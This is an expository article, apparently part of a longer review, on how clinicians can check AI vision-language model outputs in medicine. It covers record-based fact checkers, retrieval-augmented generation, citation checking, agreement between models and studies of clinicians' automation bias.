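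Those figures do not show that VeriFact is better than a clinician, because it was compared with a consensus, while the clinicians were compared with one another. If two clinicians each matched a yes-or-no consensus 94% of the time and erred independently, they would agree with each other about 89% of the time. The clinicians' 88.5% was also for short single claims rather than sentences, and VeriFact's best agreement on those claims in the preprint was 88.8%.

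High agreement is also easier to reach when most statements are true. In the preprint's worked example, 27 of 30 statements were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have scored 90%. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time on the harder cases, where at least one clinician had labelled a claim in a generated summary "not supported". When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees (33%), so the clinicians usually split on these claims.

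Splitting the text can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, that had shown no sign of various conditions. From this, the software extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot detect. Models also differed widely at this step on *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes. Gemini extracted mostly relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 extracted fewer and was inconsistent.

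VeriFact reads only text, so it can compare a draft with an earlier radiology report but not with the scan itself. If a VLM reports a nodule on this morning's X-ray, the record may contain nothing about it, in which case the right label is "not addressed" whether the nodule is real or invented. VeriFact also cannot detect facts that the draft leaves out. *DOSSIER*, an earlier system, queries the record's data tables instead of its notes, which suits claims about medications or other structured entries.

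### Does the checker read this patient's report?

Like a VLM that ignores the image, a text checker can wrongly judge a claim by how plausible it sounds in general. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, tested checkers that receive a statement, the patient's radiology report and a passage from a reference work. The statement "cardiomegaly is absent" may fit the reference passage and still be wrong for a patient whose report describes an enlarged heart.

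A simple word-matching program that never received the report had an AUROC of 0.966 on the main test set, higher than any of the five general language models tested. The program scored well because many of the false examples paired a statement with a passage that did not fit it. A high AUROC on this test therefore did not prove that a checker had used the patient's report.

To address this, the researchers trained checkers on pairs of examples with the same statement and passage but different patients' reports, one of which contradicted the statement. They set each checker to accept 90% of supported examples. Checkers trained with contradicted examples then accepted an average of 24% of AI-written statements that the report contradicted, compared with 83% for checkers trained without them. Before relying on a record checker, a hospital can run a similar test by swapping in another patient's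 report and counting how many verdicts change.

### What the record cannot settle

VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, but records contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text that clinicians have copied from note to note. A correction in a newer note does not remove the error from older notes, which the search tool may still retrieve.

Copied notes also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a condition has a prior probability of 10%, and a note that mentions it has a likelihood ratio of 3. One note raises the probability to 25%. Three independent notes would raise it to 75%, but if two of them are copies of the first, the probability should stay at 25%. The clinician needs to find the original source of the diagnosis, such as a scan or a biopsy, rather than count how often the diagnosis appears.

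Missing information is a separate problem. VeriFact agreed with clinicians less often on summaries that doctors had written. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels, agreement was only about 79%. The available records lacked emergency, outpatient and most ward notes, according to *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the final release of the test data, with 13,070 statements. The doctors had also learned things at the bedside that nobody wrote down. Many of their statements therefore had no support in the record, though they may well have been true. The same problem arises when a patient is new to a hospital.

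The instructions for an AI assistant in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) include sensible rules for these gaps. If the record contains no entry about a phone call to the referring doctor, the assistant must write "communication not documented" rather than state that no call took place. It must also preserve the source's level of certainty, so it must not report a disease as confirmed when the radiologist "cannot safely exclude" it.

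Some claims cannot be confirmed even when the image is clear and the record is complete. A CT scan can confirm that a patient has a 9 mm lung nodule, and an earlier scan can confirm that it is new, but the two scans may not show whether it is cancer. A later scan may show growth, and a biopsy can identify the cells, although the needle sometimes misses the tumour. A white patch that looks like pneumonia may need a repeat X-ray after treatment to rule out a tumour behind it. If a VLM answers "cancer" or "pneumonia" in such a case, no check available that day can confirm the diagnosis. The clinician can still verify the finding, record the diagnosis as unresolved and arrange the test that could confirm it or rule it out.

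## Can published evidence or a second model confirm an answer?

When the image and the record don't settle a question, a clinician can consult published literature or a second AI model. A paper or guideline can support a general statement, such as which diseases cause a finding, but it cannot show that the finding is on this patient's scan. A second model can read the scan, but its agreement helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. In one test on chest X-rays, two commercial models were wrong in 22% of the cases where they agreed.

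### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a search query to find relevant texts and gives them to a model before it answers. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) used software to rewrite each health claim as a search of PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. A question about an image is harder to turn into a query. A search using only the words "Is there any fluid?" leaves out what the film shows, while a search using only the film may return reports about some other finding. In *Enhancing RAG-based Medical VQA with Gated Multimodal Representations*, Jimenez-Pano, Escalante and Hernández-Farías (2026) trained a small network to combine the image and the question into one query. With this combined query, their system consistently outperformed a reference medical VLM.

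The software then fetches the best matches. In the most common set-up, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes, it has already split guidelines or papers into short passages and turned each into an embedding. It compares these with the embedding of the query, often by cosine similarity:

q·d / (|q| |d|)

where q is the query and d is a passage. A value of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A search for similar cases works the same way with images and returns the reports that radiologists wrote about the closest matches.

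Finally, the software puts the retrieved text into the prompt, and the model generates an answer, often with a citation after each statement. Nothing in this step ensures that a statement matches the passage it cites. The model can misread a passage, or cite one for a claim that none of them contains.

### Three checks on a citation

Much like Ashoo, Peng and Feng (2026) separate three questions about a citation in *When fluency outpaces provenance*: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the particular person and the intended decision.

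Tools that search a real library seldom invent sources. *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that uses retrieval, returned for 150 standard prompts. The study found no confirmed fabrications, but it did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* checked 88 of GPT-5's answers to orthopaedic exam questions. GPT-5 gave fabricated or misrepresented references in 22 of the 44 wrong answers and 7 of the 44 right ones. It answered 159 of the 203 exam questions correctly, so the sample over-represents its mistakes. If the same rates held across the whole exam, about 47% of the answers with a bad reference would be wrong, compared with 14% of those with sound references. A bad reference is therefore a good reason to distrust an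 answer, but sound references are not enough to confirm it.

A model may cite a real source that does not support its claim. Peng and Feng cite SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation that compared medical statements in language models' answers with the sources the models cited. Even when the links were valid and the model used retrieval, the sources did not always fully support the answer. An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is supported, so longer answers are more likely to fail. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a five-statement answer has about a 59% chance of being fully supported.

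*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, measured how often trial reports supported the explanations models gave for their judgements. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 used the reports of 97 randomised trials to judge each trial's risk of bias, giving an explanation for every item on a standard checklist. For each explanation, search software retrieved the five most relevant passages of the trial report. GPT-5 then labelled the explanation "supported", "contradicted", "not found" or "out of scope", and quoted the text it based the label on.

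The passages supported only 60% to 65% of the explanations, depending on the model. The judgements usually matched those of human reviewers once the researchers reduced them to two categories. This accuracy was 90% to 98% according to the paper's summary, but the detailed results include two areas of the checklist where it was 78% to 83%. On the overall risk of bias, GPT-5 reached the reviewers' conclusion every time, but the passages supported only about 63% of its explanations.

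More explanations counted as supported when the judge was given five passages instead of one, so some of the missing support may be in passages that the search did not return. GPT-5 also judged its own explanations, and models tend to be lenient with their own errors. But the test was easy in one respect, because each model already had the right document, while a model that has to find its own sources can also cite the wrong paper.

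Whether a source applies to the patient is the hardest of the three questions to automate. Suppose a guideline advises no follow-up for a 4 mm lung nodule found by chance, but excludes people with a history of cancer. A model cites it for a patient whose melanoma was removed two years ago. The guideline exists and contains the recommendation, but it doesn't apply to this patient. To notice this, the clinician has to know the patient's history and read the guideline's exclusions, which a short retrieved passage may leave out.

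An answer can pass all three checks and still be wrong because the model misread the image. Suppose a nodule measures 8 mm, but the model reports 18 mm and correctly cites a guideline that recommends prompt further tests for nodules of that size in patients like this one. The guideline's text would be the same whatever the scan showed, so its likelihood ratio for the measurement is 1, and it doesn't change the probability that 18 mm is correct. Someone has to measure the nodule again to check the model's figure.

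### How retrieval changes the answer

Retrieved text becomes part of the model's input, so it can change the answer as well as support it. Results on text-only questions are mixed. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), retrieval raised the average accuracy of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 72.8% to 78.6% on four sets of exam and research questions without patient images.

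Deka and Singh found that searching PubMed helped models little on average when they labelled 1,752 written health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. The searches helped with claims taken from research papers but often interfered with labelling claims from public-health reporting. When a claim's original paper was known, the top ten results included that paper only 22% of the time.

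In three runs with language models that returned only a label, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.33 with the claim alone, 0.34 with the retrieved abstracts and 0.65 with the reference evidence. The models could use good evidence, but the search seldom found it. Small biomedical classifiers did worse with the retrieved abstracts (0.39) than without them (0.55).

For medical images, researchers often retrieve the reports of similar cases. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MMed-RAG*, built a system that first identifies the type of image and then searches with a model trained for that type. It ranks the reports by similarity and drops everything after the first steep fall, where

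log(Sᵢ / Sᵢ₊₁) > γ

Here Sᵢ is the similarity score of the report in position i, and γ is a fixed threshold. The remaining reports go to LLaVA-Med-1.5, a small medical VLM that the researchers also fine-tuned to use retrieved text without neglecting the image. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose on all five datasets:

| Dataset | Images | LLaVA-Med-1.5 alone | With MMed-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
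| IU-Xray | Chest X-rays | 75.5% | 89.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 75.8% | 83.6% |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | Eye images | 63.0% | 87.9% |
| Quilt-1M | Pathology | 62.8% | 73.0% |
| PMC-OA | Pathology | 59.3% | 64.5% |

Fine-tuning accounted for much of the full system's gain on a combined score that averages accuracy, F1 and AUROC. It contributed 6 of the 17 points gained on IU-Xray and 11 of the 21 gained on the eye images.

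Before the fine-tuning, the model often took its answer from the retrieved text instead of the image. Xia and colleagues replaced eye images with noisy ones that had a different correct answer. They then looked at cases where the model, without retrieval, no longer gave the correct answer for the original image. When they added reports retrieved for the original image, the model returned to that answer in 55% of these cases, although the new image did not support it. Fine-tuning reduced this to 28%.

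Retrieval also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The paper puts the rate at 43%, first as a share of the originally right answers and later as a share of errors. The second definition fits the accuracy results better. If retrieval had spoiled 43% of the right answers, it would have had to correct nearly every wrong one for accuracy to rise. After fine-tuning, the rate was 8%.

Retrieving similar cases may add almost nothing to a VLM already fine-tuned for a task. In *Option-Aware Retrieval and Task-Specific VLM Adaptation for Medical VQA* (2026), an entry to a medical VQA competition, adding retrieval to a fine-tuned VLM produced at most one more right answer on the multiple-choice questions. Retrieval alone was only 20.0% accurate when the software copied the answer letter from the most similar case, because option A in one question is unrelated to option A in another. Accuracy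 rose to 57.5% when the software compared the content of the options instead.

### Findings from other patients' reports

Two X-rays can look alike even when only one of the patients is ill. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose VLM, draft reports on 100 chest X-rays, with and without the reports for the three most similar X-rays from a pool of 400. Retrieval doubled the F1 score for findings, from 0.20 to 0.40. But 76% of the drafts written with retrieval contained at least one finding that was in the retrieved reports and absent from the patient's own reference report. About 18% of the drafts written without retrieval also contained such a finding, by coincidence.

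The model copied much of this text. In 95% of the drafts, at least eight consecutive words matched a retrieved report but not the reference report. The copied details included the position of a catheter, a large goitre and an absent right breast, all from other patients.

The search matched X-rays mainly on anatomy and on how they were taken. Of the 28 patients with no labelled abnormality, 24 were paired with at least one abnormal report. Filtering by similarity would not have solved the problem. When Idoko and colleagues divided the cases into four groups from least to most similar, 80%, 80%, 60% and 84% of drafts had an added finding.

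Filtering by disease worked better in a simulation. The filter kept only reports whose findings overlapped sufficiently with the patient's, which removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved material without losing coverage of the true ones. However, the simulation used the patient's reference labels, which a clinic would not have. Idoko and colleagues conclude that a working filter would need a separate chest X-ray classifier to estimate those labels. Their study was a small pilot, and a newer model or a larger pool might do better. Even so, matching the retrieved reports gives a draft no extra support, because the model may have copied from them.

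### When three models agree

A second model can check an image more directly than a paper can, because it can read the image itself. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases and all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2%. The chance that a unanimous answer is wrong is therefore

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.512) = 1.5%

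Now suppose that one case in ten fools all three, perhaps because the disease is rare in everyone's training data. For each model to be wrong 20% of the time overall, it must also miss one in nine of the remaining cases. If those other errors are independent, the results for 1,000 cases are:

| | All errors independent | One case in ten fools all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 632 |
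| All three wrong | 8 | 101 |
| Split two to one | 480 | 267 |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| Majority answers that are wrong after a split | 20% | 11% |

The shared errors raise the rate of unanimous answers from 52% to 73%, which makes the models look more dependable even though their agreement is now weaker evidence. In the right-hand column, a unanimous answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than the majority answer after a split, because a split rules out cases where all three models give the same wrong answer.

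### Agreement after reading the same evidence

Supplying every model with the same retrieved evidence can create such shared errors. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models 169 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions. The models answered each question once without help and once with a report of evidence on the question and its options. All 34 models received the same report for a given question. An agentic system, which runs several rounds of searching and reasoning, had compiled the reports from a curated radiology reference.

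| | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of models giving the most common answer | 85% | 97% |
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Questions where the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions where at least 80% agreed but under 40% were right | 1 | 3 |

Average accuracy rose, and some of the weaker models improved most. Ministral-8B went from 54% to 76%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 85% to 88%. But the models' most common answer was right on four fewer questions. On the question with the largest drop, the share of models with the right answer fell by 79 percentage points.

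The increase from one high-agreement failure to three is too small to establish that the reports made such failures more common. Agreement also still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the reports, a median of 97% of the models supported the majority answer when it was right, compared with 59% when it was wrong. Still, 30 of 34 models agreeing would not give a clinician 30 independent pieces of evidence, because a misleading passage in the shared report could have influenced them all.

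### Two models on the same X-ray

Siam, Hossain Faruk and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested agreement between two models on images. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both judged whether each of 234 chest X-rays, given without clinical notes, showed any of a list of abnormalities. GPT-4 was right on 147 (62.8%) and Claude on 180 (76.9%). They agreed on 170, and 132 of those shared answers were right (77.6%).

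This consensus was less than one percentage point more accurate than Claude alone, though the paper presents it as an improvement. GPT-4 was nearly useless as a check on Claude, because it disagreed with 16 of Claude's 54 wrong answers (30%) and almost as large a share of its right ones (48 of 180, or 27%). The reference answer was "no" for 196 of the 234 X-rays, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 84% of the time, more often than either model or their consensus.

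The paper's most prominent figure is a consensus accuracy of 91.3% on 50 cases where the models also received clinical notes. The researchers generated these notes from the reference labels, with a phrase stating whether each finding was present, so the notes contained the answers. The figure is also inconsistent with the rest of the results, because it requires both models to have been right on 42 cases, and Claude was right on only 38 of the 50.

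### Several roles for one model

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MedMMV*, describe a more elaborate system that combines repeated attempts, retrieval and checking. A VLM first produces several short lines of reasoning about a case. Three specialised agents, which are programs built on such models, then collect evidence. One extracts facts from the notes, another describes the image and a third searches the web. The system links these facts in an "evidence graph" that records where each came from. A detector compares each line of reasoning with the graph and sends unsupported steps back for up to three rounds of revision. The system then scores each candidate:

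w₁ × evidence support + w₂ × coherence − w₃ × number of repairs

and returns the diagnosis with the highest score. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are settings, and a model judges the support and the coherence.

Using GPT-5, the system raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points on the image benchmark MedFrameQA and by 5.7 points on expert-level image questions from MedXpertQA. On PathVQA, the gain was about 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. In a blind comparison on MedXpertQA cases, 27 physicians rated the system's responses as more truthful than GPT-5's ordinary step-by-step responses (4.36 vs. 3.49 out of 5) but slightly less informative (3.94 vs. 4.17).

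It is hard to tell how much, if at all, outside evidence from the web search contributed to these gains. The paper reports tests with individual components removed, but the quality scores it lists there for the full system are identical to those it gives elsewhere for GPT-5 alone.

The system also has no independent reading of the image. If the image agent misdescribes a finding, the mistake enters the evidence graph, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot correct the graph afterwards. The detector would then compare the reasoning with a false description and might change a true statement to match it.

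Dividing the work among several agents does not guarantee better answers. Liu and colleagues ran four earlier multi-agent systems on GPT-5, and these scored between 81% and 90% on MedQA, a set of text-only exam questions. GPT-5 alone scored 99%.

### Choosing a second model

The most useful second model is one that seldom repeats the first model's mistakes. A hospital can measure this on cases where it knows the right answers, by calculating

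P(second wrong | first wrong) / P(second wrong)

If two models' errors are independent, the ratio of the second model's error rate on cases the first got wrong to its error rate on all cases is 1. In Siam and colleagues' image-only test, GPT-4 was wrong on 70% of the X-rays that Claude misread (38 of 54) and 37% of all the X-rays, a ratio of 1.9. Five or six errors in a few dozen cases would be too few to calculate this ratio reliably.

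Even before any such test, how the models were built gives some idea of how independent they are. Two products may run on the same underlying model, and then the second answer is little more than another sample from the first. Models from different developers are a better choice, especially if their training images came from different hospitals, but they may have learned from many of the same public datasets and papers. Peng and Feng warn that AI systems that appear separate can rely on overlapping sources, though they note that there is little direct evidence on how much this happens with consumer health questions.

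A different kind of model is likely to share fewer errors with a VLM. An image classifier trained to recognise 14 findings does not read the case history or compose sentences, so it cannot be misled by a suggestive referral note or by the usual wording of reports. The two may still share some errors, for example if both learned from the same mislabelled X-rays. In the CheXPoT tests, a VLM's report of pneumothorax was much stronger evidence of the condition when a separate classifier confirmed it, but the classifier also rejected many correct reports.

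A validated single-purpose device also has known error rates. Suppose a pneumothorax detector finds 90% of cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of patients without a pneumothorax. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 18. No such figure exists for a general chatbot's agreement. The device's figures hold only for patients and scanners like those in its validation study, and an alarm adds less evidence if the device and the VLM share errors, as in the ultrasound example.

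Agreement between two models is also stronger evidence when the question has more possible answers. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and they err independently, then when they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are wrong 5.9% of the time. With five options and wrong answers spread evenly over the other four, this falls to 1.5%, because two wrong models would seldom pick the same option. Real models often choose the same wrong answer, so the benefit will usually be smaller. Asking for the diagnosis or the location of a finding is still a better test than asking whether the scan is abnormal.

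To keep the answers as independent as possible, the clinician should give the second model the original image in a new chat, without the first model's answer, its description of the image or the texts it retrieved. A case history that suggests a diagnosis is also worth leaving out at first, since two models can agree on pneumonia because both read "fever and crackles". A single-purpose device avoids these problems but can check only the finding it was built for, so a pneumothorax detector can't check a nodule mentioned in the same draft report.

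## Do clinicians catch more errors with these aids?

In experiments, these aids have often helped clinicians accept right answers but not reject wrong ones, and some written explanations made readers more likely to follow a mistake. Clinicians' ability to catch such mistakes matters because the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

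### Scoring the clinician as well as the check

A benchmark scores a check by which answers it flags, but in a clinic someone has to respond to the flags, and they can change how carefully that person reads the other answers. The check described earlier flagged 14 of 100 answers, 6 of them wrong, and passed 14 other wrong ones. A clinician who reads all 100 answers carefully and spots 40% of the errors will find 8 of the 20. If the clinician reads only the flagged answers carefully, that careful reading can find at most 6, so more errors reach patients even though the check performs as it did on the benchmark.

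Overall accuracy can hide this kind of loss. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and clinicians either follow its answer or choose the opposite. Adding an explanation makes them follow the model more often:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
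| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

A study that reported only the bottom row would find no effect, although clinicians caught four fewer errors with the explanation. The result also depends on how often the model is right. If clinicians behaved the same way, the explanation would seem to help when the model is right 90% of the time (88.5 correct decisions with it, 86 without) and would do harm when the model is right 60% of the time (69 with it, 74 without). Researchers usually choose the mix of right and wrong advice, so they can produce any of these results without meaning to.

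A study therefore has to report decisions separately for right and wrong advice. A simple summary is

P(follow | advice right) − P(follow | advice wrong)

which is 40 percentage points without the explanation in this example and 25 with it. A clinician who follows everything scores zero, and so does one who ignores everything.

### Text, heatmaps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, with some information about the patient. For each X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right 70% of the time.

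Every participant worked through four sets of 20 films. One set came with the suggestion alone, and the others added a written explanation, a saliency map (a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the suggestion), or both. Participants believed they were using four different models, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions.

Accuracy across all the films did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the model's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only the written explanation were less accurate than those who saw a heatmap (by 6.2 percentage points) or both (by 7.3). They also agreed with the model more often overall, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other two kinds of explanation.

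Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median and named the four combinations:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right suggestion | Confusing | Convincing |

In one "revealing" case, the model suggested collapsed lung tissue that was not there, and its poor explanations helped participants see the mistake. In a "misleading" case, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and its explanations, which the radiologists had rated highly, drew participants towards the error. Across the misleading cases, participants with a written explanation were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the model than those without one.

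Text and heatmap together worked best in the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the suggestion. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. In the other two kinds of case, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Clinicians can't tell in advance which kind of case they are viewing, so the benefit depends on the model explaining its right answers well and its wrong answers badly. In Jin and colleagues' 2024 study, physicians found flaws in over a third of GPT-4V's explanations for right answers.

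The main analysis does not correct for the number of comparisons, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Earlier studies of marked regions, which Kayser and colleagues review, also had mixed results. One study found that visual explanations helped physicians who were not experts in the task, while another found that marking lung nodules on X-rays brought no improvement.

### Three formats for radiologists

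The text in that experiment came from a small model trained to imitate sentences in radiology reports. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested longer explanations from GPT-4 on 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. Each case included a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

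The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. A control group of 24 had no help from a model. The other three groups saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification), or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 generated each format separately from the case and its images, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

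| | Diagnosis only | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Gain in accuracy over control, in points (95% CI) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a right first diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong first diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

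The figures are given as ranges because Spitzer and colleagues report correct and incorrect explanations separately. Wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning have only one figure because GPT-4's reasoning was never correct in those cases.

Radiologists did best when they saw step-by-step reasoning, scoring significantly higher than with the plain diagnosis (by 7.2 points) or the differential (by 9.7). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists using the reasoning to identify and correct the model's errors. That explanation fits the comparison with the differential but not the one with the plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether or not they saw the reasoning behind them.

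The step-by-step group's advantage over the plain group seems to have come from the cases where GPT-4 was right. Going by the reported percentages, radiologists followed 89% of its right answers in the plain group and 92% in the step-by-step group. GPT-4 was right in 75% of cases for the plain group and 80% for the step-by-step group, so following it gave them the right diagnosis in about 67% and 74% of all cases. That difference is as large as the whole gap in accuracy between the groups, so overruling GPT-4 must have added about the same to both totals. The step-by-step group had four wrong answers to correct, though, while the plain group had five.

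Radiologists can also reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group scored below 80%. If 74 percentage points of that score came from following right advice, the radiologists corrected at most 6 of every 20 wrong answers, although they rejected about 14.

The differential diagnosis carried the greatest risk. Radiologists who saw five options adopted the first one in most cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. On the measure of reliance above, the plain diagnosis scores about 61 points, step-by-step reasoning 62 and the differential at most 25.

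GPT-4 failed on different cases with different prompts, which complicates all these comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than both other formats in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Clinicians' accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the differential and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis. These percentages are consistent with a subset of eight cases, and GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all eight because accuracy was so high. The subset therefore can't show whether any format helps clinicians catch errors, though it suggests that a differential does little harm when the model's first choice is right.

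The figures on following bad advice are based on only four to seven wrong answers per format, and GPT-4 is an old model. Spitzer and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Its result for step-by-step text doesn't necessarily contradict Kayser and colleagues' warning about written explanations, because the two experiments used different text, readers and tasks. A reader can find more to disagree with in 190 words of reasoning than in a sentence that names the evidence for pneumonia on an X-ray, and specialists are better able to disagree.

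### Persuasion and expertise

Expertise did matter in a later experiment with chest images. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the study, which Song and colleagues published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers assessed 100 cases with X-ray, CT, MRI or PET images and received a suggested diagnosis with a rationale. The suggestions came either from GPT-5, which used radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, or from GPT-4o, which used the images directly and was right 27% of the time.

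When a suggestion came with a higher-quality rationale, readers were less likely to reject it if it was right (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept it if it was wrong (1.71). If readers would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 raises that to 53%. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), which would lower the same 40% to 26%.

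In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a tumour of the pleura, but the model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma. Its rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described the position of the mass and how it took up contrast. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. Readers can check observations like these, but when a description fits two tumours equally well, confirming it doesn't help to choose between them.

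Confident model outputs were also associated with better use of the advice (odds ratio 3.82), though less strongly among experts. This is weak support for displaying a confidence score, because confident answers are more likely to be right, and readers who follow them will do better even if the score itself has no influence. A direct test would be to show the score to some readers and hide it from others. AuntMinnie also credits the radiologists' descriptions with raising the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%, but the two set-ups also used different models, and a radiologist who has described the image has already done much of the reading.

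Explanations seem to do little for less experienced readers except make them more inclined to agree with the AI. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a similar pattern in a *Nature Medicine* study in which non-experts judged from images whether moles were cancerous. Every kind of explanation improved their accuracy, but largely because they deferred to the AI, and explanations from a language model were especially persuasive. Deference improves accuracy only when the model is better than the person, and it doesn't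 help the person notice when that is not the case.

### Errors that nobody points out

Clinicians ordinarily get no hint that an output contains a mistake. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o had generated for simulated encounters. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

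A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because someone who marked 16% of all statements at random would also detect about 16% of the hallucinations. Even so, at this detection rate, a text with ten false statements would still contain about eight of them on average after review. Ashoo's account does not mention images, so the figure may not apply to drafts that a reader can check against an image. It also concerns junior clinicians, and experienced ones may do better.

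Clinicians follow wrong advice even when they have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in summer 2025 and published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six clinical vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources as they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

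Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six vignettes scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, the 14.4-point drop in correct first-choice diagnoses across all six would be about 29 points on those three.

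Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups did. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation may therefore have been even larger.

The trial can't establish Ashoo's conclusion that training in AI makes no difference to automation bias, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it measures the harm from errors in the advice, not whether physicians would do better without the advice. The published abstract mentions no images. An X-ray would give physicians something to check the advice against, but they might also see in it what the advice had led them to expect.

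### Trust is not accuracy

Developers often present explanations and visible evidence as ways to earn clinicians' trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured trust directly by asking three physicians to compare outputs on 315 cases with images. The outputs came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 without tools, and o3 with tools such as image analysis, clinical calculators and literature search. The physicians could see o3's tool use.

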